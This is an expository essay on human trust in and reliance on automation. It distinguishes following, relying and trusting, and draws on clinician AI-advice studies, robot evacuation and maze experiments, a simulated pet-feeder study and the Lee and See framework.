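# Blind Trust and Informed Reliance on Automation

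## What following, relying and trusting mean

Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, study trust in automated systems such as autopilots, alarms, navigation devices, diagnostic aids and, increasingly, AI systems that give advice. People sometimes accept a system's recommendation when they should refuse it, and researchers often attribute this to trust. But people may also follow a system because they are unsure of their own answer, do not know that the system fails, or are too busy to check, and their behavior looks the same to an observer in each case.

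In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 registered nurses and nine physicians to work through 21 short fictional patient cases each. Every case came with a diagnosis and a recommendation from a language model, which the participant accepted or rejected before learning whether it was correct. Participants gained ten points for a right decision and lost ten for a wrong one. The first four recommendations were correct. The researchers had deliberately made the fifth wrong, and 28 of the 68 participants accepted it.

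Suppose one of the 28 was a nurse. She may have trusted the system, in the ordinary sense that she expected it to diagnose the patient correctly. She may have been unsure, and accepted the diagnosis because she had no better one. In that case she lacked self-confidence, the belief that she could do the task correctly without the system. She may not have considered that the system could err, since feedback had just confirmed four recommendations in a row. Or she may have had too little time. Half the participants had 45 seconds per case to read about the patient, weigh the recommendation and answer five questions. That can cause mental overload, a state in which the task demands more attention or time than the person has.

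The click alone is not enough to distinguish these accounts, and more than one may be true of the same nurse. The trust ratings help a little. At the fifth case, the average score dropped to about 3.5 on a seven-point scale, but that average includes both people who accepted the advice and people who refused it. Over the whole experiment, the clinicians accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations while rating them about three quarters of a point lower than correct ones. Choudhury and colleagues caution that this does not establish that anyone noticed an error and accepted the recommendation anyway.

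Even very experienced people can follow wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Inexperienced readers may have followed the suggestions more because they were less sure of their own judgment. Very experienced readers may also read faster, which leaves them time to check, or may have seen software fail often enough to expect it.

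### The act and the attitude

Following has the simplest meaning of the three terms. A person follows a system when she accepts its advice or its action in a particular case, whatever the reason. All 28 participants followed the system in this sense.

Relying on a system goes further than following it, because the person acts so that the outcome depends on the system doing its job. A physician who reaches a diagnosis herself and then accepts a recommendation that matches it has followed the system without relying on it, because she would have treated the patient the same way without it. Reliance can also go on for hours without the person ever deciding to accept anything. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much of the later work draws on, describes how the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The ship drifted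 off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

Some experimenters ask people for an answer before showing them the system's, so that they don't count people who already agreed with the system as following it. They can then compute the share of disagreements in which a person switches from their first answer to the system's. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) calls this the switch rate, while *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) calls the same measure dependence.

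Trust, unlike reliance, is an attitude. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain of the outcome and vulnerable to it. A person can hold an attitude without acting on it, and Lee and See think that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, but never find the time to switch it on. Lee and See warn that if researchers called the behaviour itself trust, they would confuse the effect of trust with that of workload or self-confidence.

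The second half of Lee and See's definition matters as much as the first. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports interviews with people who use AI to describe objects they cannot see. One participant double-checks the AI when the object is medicine, but does not care whether a can of soda is Coke or Pepsi. The paper describes this as trust that varies with the stakes. Under Lee and See's definition, the soda hardly involves trust, because the participant has nothing to lose.

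Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed 83 papers for three elements of trust: vulnerability, positive expectations and an attitude. The experiments did not fully include these elements, so some may have measured something other than trust. The nurse with the fifth case also had little at stake, since there was no real patient and the possible loss was ten points.

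Other authors define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, on the expectation that the party will do what matters to the person. This definition comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who wrote about trust between people in 1995. Lee and See reject it because willingness is already an intention to act. The two definitions are easy to confuse, and *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) credits Lee and See with the one they rejected. A clinician may think well of an AI system but refuse to use it because she would be blamed for its mistakes. She would have the attitude that Lee and See call trust, but not the willingness that the 1995 definition requires.

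Since nobody can observe an attitude directly, researchers mostly use reported trust, which is what a person says about her trust on a rating scale or in an interview. Holland and colleagues had people rate on a slider how much they agreed with one sentence, "I can trust the automated detection system". Choudhury and colleagues averaged three ratings: how much the clinician trusted the recommendation, how transparent she found it, and how likely she was to act on it. The last rating measures an intention, and it came after the accept-or-reject question on the same screen, so some people may have matched their answer to the choice they had just made. Reported trust also differs from trust experience, which is what it is like for the person to trust, if it is like anything.

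### Alarms, and a second meaning of reliance

Researchers who study alarms use the word reliance more narrowly. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking no action while it stays silent.

Compliance with alarms and reliance on silence have different grounds. Suppose a basement floods on ten days out of 1,000, and a water sensor detects all ten floods but also sounds on 40 dry days. Four in five alarms are false, so the owner has some reason not to rush down to check. Silence always means the floor is dry, so she doesn't need to check when the sensor is quiet. Low compliance and complete reliance are both sensible with this device, and a single trust score would hide the difference.

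In an earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students searched for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator and kept responding to it even when its warnings were not valid. The paper suggests that compliance and reliance may be two dimensions of trust in warnings. This description treats both behaviours as parts of an attitude.

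Outside alarm research, writers use the word reliance loosely. Holland and colleagues chose the word dependence instead because they think reliance and compliance apply mostly to settings with alarms. Spillner and colleagues note that some authors use reliance for the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a person's answer matches the system's, while others use it for trust in automated systems generally. A report that reliance rose in an experiment may therefore mean that people stopped checking for problems while an alarm was silent, that they agreed with an AI more often, or only that they trusted it more.

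### Trust that fits, and advice that is wrong

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. They use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. Someone who trusts an aid that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. They use "specificity" for whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, as when a pilot trusts the autopilot to hold altitude but not to land in a crosswind.

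Overreliance, by contrast, is a behaviour in which a person follows the system's advice when it is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is correct. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, although Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found three competing ways of scoring this in the 22 studies they reviewed. In the clinicians' experiment, overreliance occurred on 50% of the wrong recommendations and underreliance on about 16% of the correct ones. The underreliance figure includes some cases in which time ran out before anyone answered.

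Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance. A user may correctly believe that an aid is right in 95 cases out of 100. If she cannot tell which five recommendations are wrong, and would do worse on her own, her best policy is to accept all 100. She then overrelies on the aid in the five cases where it is wrong.

Authors who define overtrust by what a user does cannot describe this user's case. Spillner and colleagues describe overtrust as "accepting incorrect AI recommendations". By that definition, she overtrusts the machine five times, although her view of it is accurate. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* first defines overtrust as confidence that a system does not warrant, and later uses the word for blind acceptance.

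### Two questions inside one phrase

The term "blind trust" has the same problem. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) uses it for people who accept AI decisions without critical evaluation, then calls this over-reliance in the next sentence. In a stricter sense, blind trust means trusting a system without knowing, or without checking, how well it performs. Informed reliance means relying on a system while knowing roughly how often and where it fails, and accepting that risk.

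Blind trust and informed reliance, which people often treat as opposites, differ in two separate ways. Trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour like reliance, and "blind" and "informed" describe whether the person knows the system's limits. Some people who follow a satnav trust it and others don't, and each group includes people who know its limits and people who don't.

| | Knows where the satnav fails | Does not know |
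|---|---|---|
| **Trusts it** | A commuter knows that the maps lag behind new roads, and still counts on the satnav to get her to a job interview on time. | A tourist has never seen a satnav fail, feels sure of the route, and turns onto a farm track. |
| **Does not trust it** | A courier has seen it go wrong at the same industrial estate for months and expects trouble again, but his employer insists on the route. | A man in a borrowed car has no opinion of the device. He turns where the arrow points because heavy traffic leaves him no time to think. |

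Only the tourist's case is blind trust. The commuter's is informed reliance, and so is the courier's if he accepts the risk. The man in the borrowed car fits neither description, although a passenger could easily mistake him for the tourist.

Some people are in the courier's position. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science who doubted AI's competence but used it heavily. One called it terrible at math and added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Another, who knew that it makes mistakes but could check it in private with nobody to judge the question, used it "way more than I probably should". Eight interviews are enough to show that people can doubt AI and still use it heavily, but too few to establish how common this is. As the second student's remark illustrates, a person can also know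 a system's faults and still rely on it more than she thinks wise. Knowledge of those faults varies in detail, since knowing that AI makes mistakes in math is more specific than knowing only that it makes mistakes.

These distinctions matter most to someone who wants fewer people to accept wrong advice. The tourist would learn something from a warning, but the courier already knows what it would say. Training in the task would help the nurse who accepted the fifth recommendation because she had no answer of her own. A lighter workload, or more than 45 seconds, would help the nurse who never got to look. Choudhury and colleagues similarly argue that people who doubt their own ability to use an AI system safely may report low trust in it, and that these people need training rather than better explanations from the system.

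Warnings that lower trust could also lead people to avoid a system altogether instead of judging its advice better, according to earlier work cited in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of risk messages for people who consult language models about their health. The students, by contrast, already distrusted the AI but kept using it. They were drawn to it because it was always available and nobody was watching, so Pal and colleagues doubt that a more accurate or better explained system would curb their overuse.

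## The view that following advice is itself trust

Some researchers who study robots would say that the students who doubt AI but still use it heavily do trust it. They hold that a person trusts a system when she risks something by relying on it, and that her questionnaire answers matter less. Lee and See reject this view because workload or self-doubt can also lead people to rely on a system, but there are good arguments for it.

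A person who rates her trust in a system six out of seven loses nothing if the system then fails, and she may choose six only because it seems the agreeable answer. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) suggests this explanation for cases in which people report trusting a robot but tend not to use it. People can also misdescribe what they did. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports that recordings of people's movements during evacuations often conflict with their accounts.

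People also trust many things they have never thought about. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) gives the examples of getting food from a local bakery, swallowing a medicine and boarding a plane. The bakery's customer expresses trust by eating the bread, even though she may have no opinion to report on a rating scale.

For safety, the act of following matters most. If a robot in a burning building heads for a blocked exit and thirty people follow it, all thirty are in danger, including those who had a low opinion of the robot and followed because they had no better idea.

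Robinette, Howard and Wagner treat the choice to use a guide robot as a yes-or-no measure of trust, because anyone who chooses the robot accepts the risk that it will fail. Researchers have not settled on this measure, though. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) describe a division between researchers who ask people how much they trust a robot and those who count how often people comply with it. Their own study uses both measures.

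Even Robinette, Howard and Wagner define trust as a belief that the other party will act to reduce a risk one has taken. On that definition, a choice is evidence of the belief, but good evidence only if the person had no other reason to make it. Careful design can remove some of the other reasons. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), Violette, Wu and colleagues showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, sometimes unsuccessfully. After each video, participants bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. If both bets pay the same, someone who wants to win will back the robot only if she thinks it succeeds more than half the time, whereas people in an evacuation don't face such a simple choice.

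### The evacuation experiment

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, staged a fire to find out whether people would follow a robot that had just lost its way. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher. It led each volunteer to a conference room, but for some it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the conference room door, the robot stood in the smoke, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer had come in through a different door, which was marked with exit signs.

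All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it perform badly minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those people to refuse.

They then tested what would stop people from following the robot. In one variant the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. In another it pointed to a dark room that had no visible exit and was blocked by furniture. Most people in the dark-room variant still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Since the first 26 all followed the robot, 11 of the 16 people in the variants must have done so too.

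When everyone follows the robot, a yes-or-no measure of following cannot show a decline in trust. A volunteer who trusted the robot completely on arrival, but only slightly after it circled the wrong room, would still count as a follower. Someone who equates following with trust would therefore conclude that the robot's failure minutes earlier had no effect on trust, even if trust had fallen.

The researchers offered more than one explanation. Wagner, a co-author, thought people believed that such robots "know more about the world than they really do". The team also suspected that the robot had become an authority figure, whom people are more likely to trust under time pressure. Booth and colleagues add that several participants, when asked why they had ignored an obvious way out, cited the lit-up sign on the robot. Such a sign might persuade someone that the robot is competent, or it might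 work like a uniform, so that she obeys without judging its competence.

Some participants may not have believed the fire was real. Wagner later wrote that it is difficult to stage a convincing emergency because people know they are in an experiment, and that if they are not convinced, the value of the data is uncertain. A volunteer who suspected that the smoke was part of the study had little reason to fear taking the wrong exit. She might have followed the robot to finish the task, because it had guided her from the start, or because walking away from it felt rude. She could have had any of these motives without expecting the robot to know the way.

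### The same question in a maze

Robinette, Howard and Wagner had also run two online experiments that show more directly how following a robot can differ from trusting it. Participants walked through a virtual maze twice and decided before each round whether to use a robot guide. Depending on the group, the robot led straight to the exit, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in the wrong corner. Afterwards participants could say that they had trusted the robot, that they had not, or that trust had played no part in their decision. The researchers added the third answer because some people in a pilot study thought that saying they had not trusted the robot meant they had actively distrusted it.

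In the first experiment, people could lose a one-dollar bonus, which began to shrink after 30 seconds. Of 60 people whose robot had failed in the first round, 42 chose it again. Twenty of those 42 did not report trusting it, and 12 of the 20 said they were curious. A measure based on the choice alone would have counted all 42 as trusting. Even among people with a good robot, one participant said they trusted its programmers but not the robot.

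The second experiment replaced the bonus with a pretend emergency, in which participants "survived" only if they found the exit within a minute. Of 60 people, 31 went back to a robot that had failed, and ten of those 31 did not report trust. Robinette, Howard and Wagner conclude that small sums of money may be a poor way to study trust, because curiosity and fun can outweigh them. Their result gives the behavioural view some support. People with more to lose are less likely to act out of curiosity or fun, so their behaviour is better evidence of what they expect. However, the emergency was a game, and eight of the ten still gave curiosity as their reason.

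These results are hard to reconcile with those from the smoke-filled hallway, where nobody abandoned the failed robot, whereas about half did in the online simulation of an emergency. Robinette, Howard and Wagner acknowledge the conflict and say it is difficult to determine which setting is closer to a real fire. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that danger itself may make people more willing to follow a robot, since they can share the blame with it if things go badly.

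In a later virtual evacuation that Wagner describes, 75% of people followed a robot that led them to an exit, and 60% did if it had made an earlier mistake. When people saw a crowd running the other way, the share fell to 45% for a robot with no mistakes and below 12% for one that had made a mistake. When several robots stood at corners and pointed the way, instead of one robot leading, only 27% followed, even with no earlier mistake and no crowd. Whether people followed depended on the crowd and the manner of guidance as well as the robot's record. A person who ran with the crowd might reasonably have taken it as evidence that the robot was wrong, or might equally have feared being left behind, and her path would be the same in either case.

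People also follow robots in more recent experiments in real buildings. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 112 people in which a smoke alarm went off without warning, and about 95% followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. In one condition of another paper from the group, *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), 12 of 14 people followed. An experimenter had introduced the robot as their guide, it had led them to the correct room, and both exits were clearly marked. They had no reason to prefer either exit, so following the robot was sensible, or at least harmless. Yet the share who followed was about the same as in 2016, when half the participants had good reason to refuse.

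### The pet-feeding experiment

Participants in the evacuation experiments had little time to get to know the robot. To study how trust grows over weeks of use, Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine a 28-day safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. On each simulated day, participants chose between two trips. They could spend the day in the jungle and see pictures and interesting facts, or watch a dull video of a car trip to another village, where they could check that the robot had fed the cat and call for help if it had not. The cat could survive two and a half days without food.

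The robot worked perfectly for three weeks and then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth. Anyone who went on safari throughout those days lost the cat. Of the 110 cats, 64 (58.2%) died.

| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

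Over the first three weeks, trust ratings rose and checking fell, as one would expect if people checked less because they trusted more. In the fourth week, the ratings collapsed but checking hardly changed. Much of this apparent mismatch is due to timing, because participants gave the last rating at the end of the week, after the failures, while their checks were spread over the whole week, including days before anything had gone wrong.

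Checking every other day, or three or four times a week, would always have caught the failure in time, but the average participant checked less often. Participants knew how long the cat could last, so they could have worked out that this schedule was safe. Most seem to have relied on a run of good days instead, which could not show that the robot would never miss two feedings in a row.

Before the trip, each participant had also watched a video of the robot preparing food well or badly, and had read enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. Those who saw the good demonstration gave an average rating of 6.5 before leaving, compared with 3.5 for those who saw the bad one. But the demonstration did not significantly affect how often people checked. Cats died in 64% of cases after a good demonstration and 52% after a bad one, a difference that could be due to chance in a group this size.

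The demonstration therefore affected trust if trust means what people report, but there is no clear sign that it did if trust means skipping a check. The gap between the measures may be smaller than it looks, because the two groups' ratings differed by less than a point after one week of successful feeding, leaving little difference in reported trust to affect the checks. It would take larger bodies of evidence to show whether people who report more trust generally rely more.

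The stakes were also odd, because no real cat was at risk but participants who checked had to sit through a boring car trip. Participants said they liked the jungle videos and preferred them to the drive, so some may have skipped checks because they wanted to see more of the jungle. Ullrich and colleagues concede that people might choose differently if their own pet's life were in danger. However, pet owners lost their imaginary cats about as often as other people (51% against 63%), and the difference was again not significant.

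### Wishful thinking and habit

Ullrich and colleagues suggest that some people who skipped a check believed the robot was reliable because it was convenient, not because they had calmly judged it to be so. They draw on Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people try to keep their beliefs, attitudes and behaviour consistent and change one of them when they conflict. A smoker who does not want to quit may decide that nobody has fully proved the harm. Likewise, a participant who wants another day in the jungle may decide that the robot is completely reliable, because otherwise she would have to spend the day in a car.

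In this account, a person skips the check and then comes to trust the feeder so that she can be at peace with what she has done. The usual explanation is that she skips the check because she already trusts the feeder. The experiment cannot separate the two, because participants rated their trust after each week of choices, and ratings would rise and checks would fall in either case.

By the end of the week, such a person may sincerely expect the robot to feed the cat, rather than merely act as if she trusted it. That expectation is the attitude Lee and See have in mind. Hers is unusual in where it came from and what could change it. More evidence might not help much, since she has a reason not to look for it. Ullrich and colleagues think wishful thinking may be especially strong when people feel they have no alternative to the technology, and give nuclear energy as an example.

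They also admit that a person may have no particular belief. A driver who has grown used to a red warning light may keep driving without asking whether her car is still safe. By the third week of the safari, choosing the jungle may have become a similar routine.

### Counting accidents and preventing them

Ullrich and colleagues propose to use "overtrust" for any case in which someone "seemingly trusts—or at least uses—a system beyond its actual capabilities". They call the question of whether genuine trust, altered belief or wishful thinking causes the behaviour a "quite academic discussion", since all of them can affect behaviour in the same way. A designer who knows that people are prone to any of these has a duty to guard against the result.

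Treating the act of following advice as trust is reasonable for counting accidents. The count of 64 dead cats is the same whether their owners were confident, hopeful or bored. An investigator who had to establish each owner's state of mind before recording a death would never finish, and the record would be no more useful.

Even so, the wide definition has the odd consequence of treating two people differently when only luck separates them. Two participants might both check twice a week and think equally well of the robot. One checks on the second day of the failure and saves the cat, while the other checks on the day before it starts and loses hers. Only the second has used the robot beyond its limits. Ullrich and colleagues partly anticipate this when they admit that the design might seem "unfair", since everybody would trust a machine that had worked so many times.

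A count of past accidents is also a weak guide to future ones if nobody knows what caused the behaviour behind them. If all 26 volunteers in the hallway followed the robot because they thought the smoke was a trick, the result would be weak evidence of what people would do in a real fire, with no experimenter to rely on. If they followed because a lit-up machine with a sign looked official, the result might apply fairly well to real fires, at least for robots with signs.

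The reason a person follows a machine's advice matters most when choosing a remedy, and here the argument of Ullrich and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the remedies they discuss. They consider building small, harmless failures into machines, such as a coffee maker that pours too much water about every third time. They doubt that users or manufacturers would accept this, and think subtler signs of imperfection, such as faulty grammar in a dialogue system, are more realistic. Both remedies should work on a person whose confidence comes from an unbroken run of success, but they should be much less effective for someone who uses the machine out of curiosity or has a motive to explain the failure away.

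The experiments have in effect already tried to remedy "overtrust" by lowering trust. Half the volunteers in the evacuation saw the robot fail, and all of them still followed it. A bad demonstration cut trust in the pet feeder by three points before the trip but had no clear effect on checks or deaths. In the maze with the cash bonus, a failure reduced reported trust, but most people still went back to the robot. Anyone relying on this remedy might have been disappointed in all three cases. A quicker way to check on the cat would probably have helped the participant who did not want to miss the jungle more than lowering trust. The volunteer who obeyed the sign might have needed permission to ignore it.

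Booth and colleagues take the behavioural definition further in their dormitory experiment. They sent a small robot to the locked doors of student residences at Harvard, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Three of 16 people walking alone let it in, but 16 of 21 did when it carried a box of cookies and appeared to be making a delivery. They count every successful entry as overtrust, which they define as a person's belief that the robot will neither deceive her nor put her at risk.

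Several people who let the robot in do not seem to have held that belief. One student said she had opened the door only to share the video on Snapchat. In 15 of the 72 trials, participants mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. Some may have thought of a bomb only in the interview afterwards, when the researchers asked about concerns. But if a person suspects a bomb while holding the door, their dangerous mistake is not that they overrate the robot's good intentions. Booth and colleagues suggest that such people may have assumed somebody else would deal with the threat, or that people may find it rude to shut a robot out.

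Later papers often overlook this difference. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, quotes a definition of overtrust as misunderstanding the risk of an action and lists the evacuation experiment as an example, though its main result was how many people followed the robot. The paper also describes work by Salem and colleagues in which a robot's erratic behaviour lowered people's opinion of its trustworthiness but did not affect their willingness to carry out its odd requests. If overtrust is a mistaken belief about risk, those participants are a doubtful example of it, because they rightly came to see the robot as less trustworthy. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from Wagner's own research group, describes the tendency to overtrust evacuation robots as definitely demonstrated but is more guarded about the causes, adding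 that many factors remain unexplored.

Wagner's review also contains a practical reason to distinguish compliance from trust. He treats the percentage of people who follow a robot as a measure of their trust in it. He also recommends that evacuation robots behave like authority figures, with police-style beacon lights and forceful gestures, so that more people comply. This may well save lives in a fire. But if a team added a beacon and compliance rose from 60% to 80%, by that measure they would have to report that people now trusted the robot more, even if nobody thought it was any better at finding the exit.

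## The view that trust is an attitude that leads to reliance

Researchers who treat trust as an attitude could say that the beacon raised compliance without changing trust. For them, trust is one of several causes of reliance, and a change in any of the others can also change what people do.

Much of the psychological research on trust in AI starts from a model that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) set out in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. Their model describes trust between people who work together, and Lee and See later developed a similar account of trust in machines.

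### From judging a system to relying on it

In the model, a person begins by judging another party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee looking for a mentor. One candidate may know the company well and behave honourably but have no particular attachment to her, so she may not want to tell him about her mistakes. Another may wish her well but know so little about the company that he damages her career. How much she trusts each candidate depends on these judgments and on her general readiness to trust people. Mayer and colleagues use "blind trust" for an extreme form of that readiness, found in people who repeatedly trust where most others would not.

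Trust carries no risk by itself. A supervisor can be willing to let an employee handle an important account without handing it over, and she takes a risk only when she hands it over. Mayer and colleagues propose that she compares her trust in the employee with the risk she sees in the situation, and hands over the account if the trust is greater. By risk they mean the possible gains and losses, such as the value of the client's business, apart from her opinion of this employee. She might therefore give him a small account and keep a large one herself, even though she trusts him equally in both cases.

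The model also allows for people who only appear to trust. An employee who distrusts a colleague may still cooperate with him because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her, or because she has no alternative. She is like the courier who follows the satnav because his employer insists on the route.

A machine has no goodwill towards its user, so Lee and See describe the grounds for trusting it as performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust can begin with any of these. Operators who had read what a system was for sometimes trusted it before they had seen it do anything.

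Lee and See then borrow a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a factory operator may believe that an automatic pump controller has kept the flow steady all week. She comes to trust it, decides to use it for the next batch, and switches it on.

Other factors can interfere at each later step. Her workload, her self-confidence, the risk, and the effort of setting up the controller affect whether she decides to use it. Lee and See also list exploratory behaviour, which would cover the people in the maze who went back to a failed robot out of curiosity. Even after deciding to use the controller, she may run out of time or set it up wrongly.

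In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) found that operators of a simulated plant based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. The operators tended to use automation they trusted and reject automation they distrusted, which supports the view that trust leads to reliance.

Reliance also affects trust. An operator who controls a pump by hand cannot see how well the automatic controller would have done, so she has little chance to discover that her distrust is mistaken. Lee and See suggest that this can cause a small initial difference in trust between two operators to grow. One switches the controller on, sees it work and trusts it more, while the other keeps to manual control and may trust it less and less. After a month, an observer would find that the operator who trusts the controller more is the one who uses it, but much of the difference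 in trust would be a result of using it.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

The best-known evidence that trust only partly explains reliance comes from Lee's experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) describes four experiments in which people ran the plant using manual or automatic control. They rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, found that people tended to choose automatic control when their trust in the controllers exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when the reverse was true.

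A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of three controllers. These figures are very high for a study of attitudes and behaviour, but trust and self-confidence explain only part of them. A time-series model of this kind also predicts an operator's current behaviour from her recent behaviour, and people often carry on as they were. The individual biases, which corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, contributed as well. Parasuraman and Riley, who reviewed research on automation use in 1997, likewise thought that large individual differences make use difficult to predict.

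Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, report that operators changed to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances spoiled manual control, very few changed to automatic, and some continued by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. If the operators who stayed in manual control were comparing their trust in the automation with their self-confidence, their self-confidence must have stayed high while their performance collapsed. Otherwise, they were not making the comparison then, perhaps because they were busy trying to save the plant.

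Self-confidence can be wrong. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, the experimenters modelled an automated system on the participants' own behaviour so that it performed exactly as well as they did, yet the participants had more confidence in themselves than in the system. In another, a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

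Later researchers have kept the comparison but found it less decisive. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), Patton reports three experiments in which people first did a task both with and without automation and then chose whether to use it. In the first experiment, about 150 students dispatched delivery trucks as the trucks filled up, while also matching package codes. An automated alert signaled when to dispatch a truck and was right for 13 of every 15 trucks. The students had two chances to turn it on.

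Students who refused the alert both times trusted it less than the others did, but those who used it twice trusted it no more than those who used it once. Self-confidence differed across all three groups. It was highest among students who never used the alert and lowest among those who used it both times. The gap between self-confidence and trust also differed across all three groups.

Students who had first done the task by hand were more likely to choose the alert than those who had started with the alert. Trust and self-confidence do not explain the difference, because the average gap between them was almost the same in both groups (1.00 and 1.03 points on a ten-point scale). Patton suggests that students who had started by hand could see more clearly how much the alert helped.

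In the third experiment, 86 people tried to identify which of several ships on a screen was hunting or shadowing their own, and could turn on an aid that highlighted suspects. The table shows how each rating correlated with how often people used the aid. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Ships on screen | Trust in the aid | Self-confidence | Trust minus self-confidence |
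|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.32 |
| 2 | −0.21 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 0.16 | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| 28 | 0.31 | −0.09 | 0.28 |

Across all conditions, the difference between trust and self-confidence predicted use better than trust did, but only slightly better than self-confidence alone. Its correlation with use was 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. With two ships on the screen, the difference predicted almost nothing. With 28, trust alone did about as well as the difference. Perhaps with only two ships to watch, people thought mainly about whether they needed help, while with 28 they knew they needed it and thought about whether the aid was any good.

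Patton's figures are much lower than Lee's partly because the two measured different things. Lee followed each operator from trial to trial, so his model could use past behaviour and personal bias. Patton mostly compared one person with another, and people use rating scales differently. Subtracting one rating from another also makes the result noisier, because it combines the errors in both. To avoid this, Patton tried asking people directly whether the automation was better than they were at the task.

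The timing of the ratings is a more serious problem. Participants rated their trust and self-confidence after choosing, because Patton did not want the questions to influence the choice. As with the clinicians, some may have adjusted their ratings to fit the choice they had just made.

People's confidence in their own ability also matters more than their actual ability. In Patton's second experiment, which used an earlier version of the ship task, people's accuracy without the aid barely correlated with how often they turned it on (0.007). On average, they found the hostile ship and identified its behaviour 26% of the time alone and 43% of the time with the aid. Yet some never used it, including a few who reported high trust and low self-confidence.

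### A simple decision rule

A simplified rule with invented numbers illustrates why behaviour alone does not reveal trust. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth 0. A person thinks that an aid has a probability p(aid) of being right, and that she has a probability p(self) of being right if she works the answer out herself. Working it out takes time and effort, which reduces her payoff by c on the same scale.

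On average, she expects p(aid) from following the aid and p(self) − c from doing the work. She therefore follows if

p(aid) > p(self) − c

In the three cases below, she always thinks that the aid is right 70% of the time.

| p(aid) | p(self) | c | p(self) − c | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | Declines the advice |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | Follows it |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 | Follows it |

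Compared with the first case, she is less sure of herself in the second and finds the work more of a burden in the third. An observer who saw her decline the aid on Monday and follow it on Tuesday might conclude that she had come to trust it, although her opinion of it had not changed.

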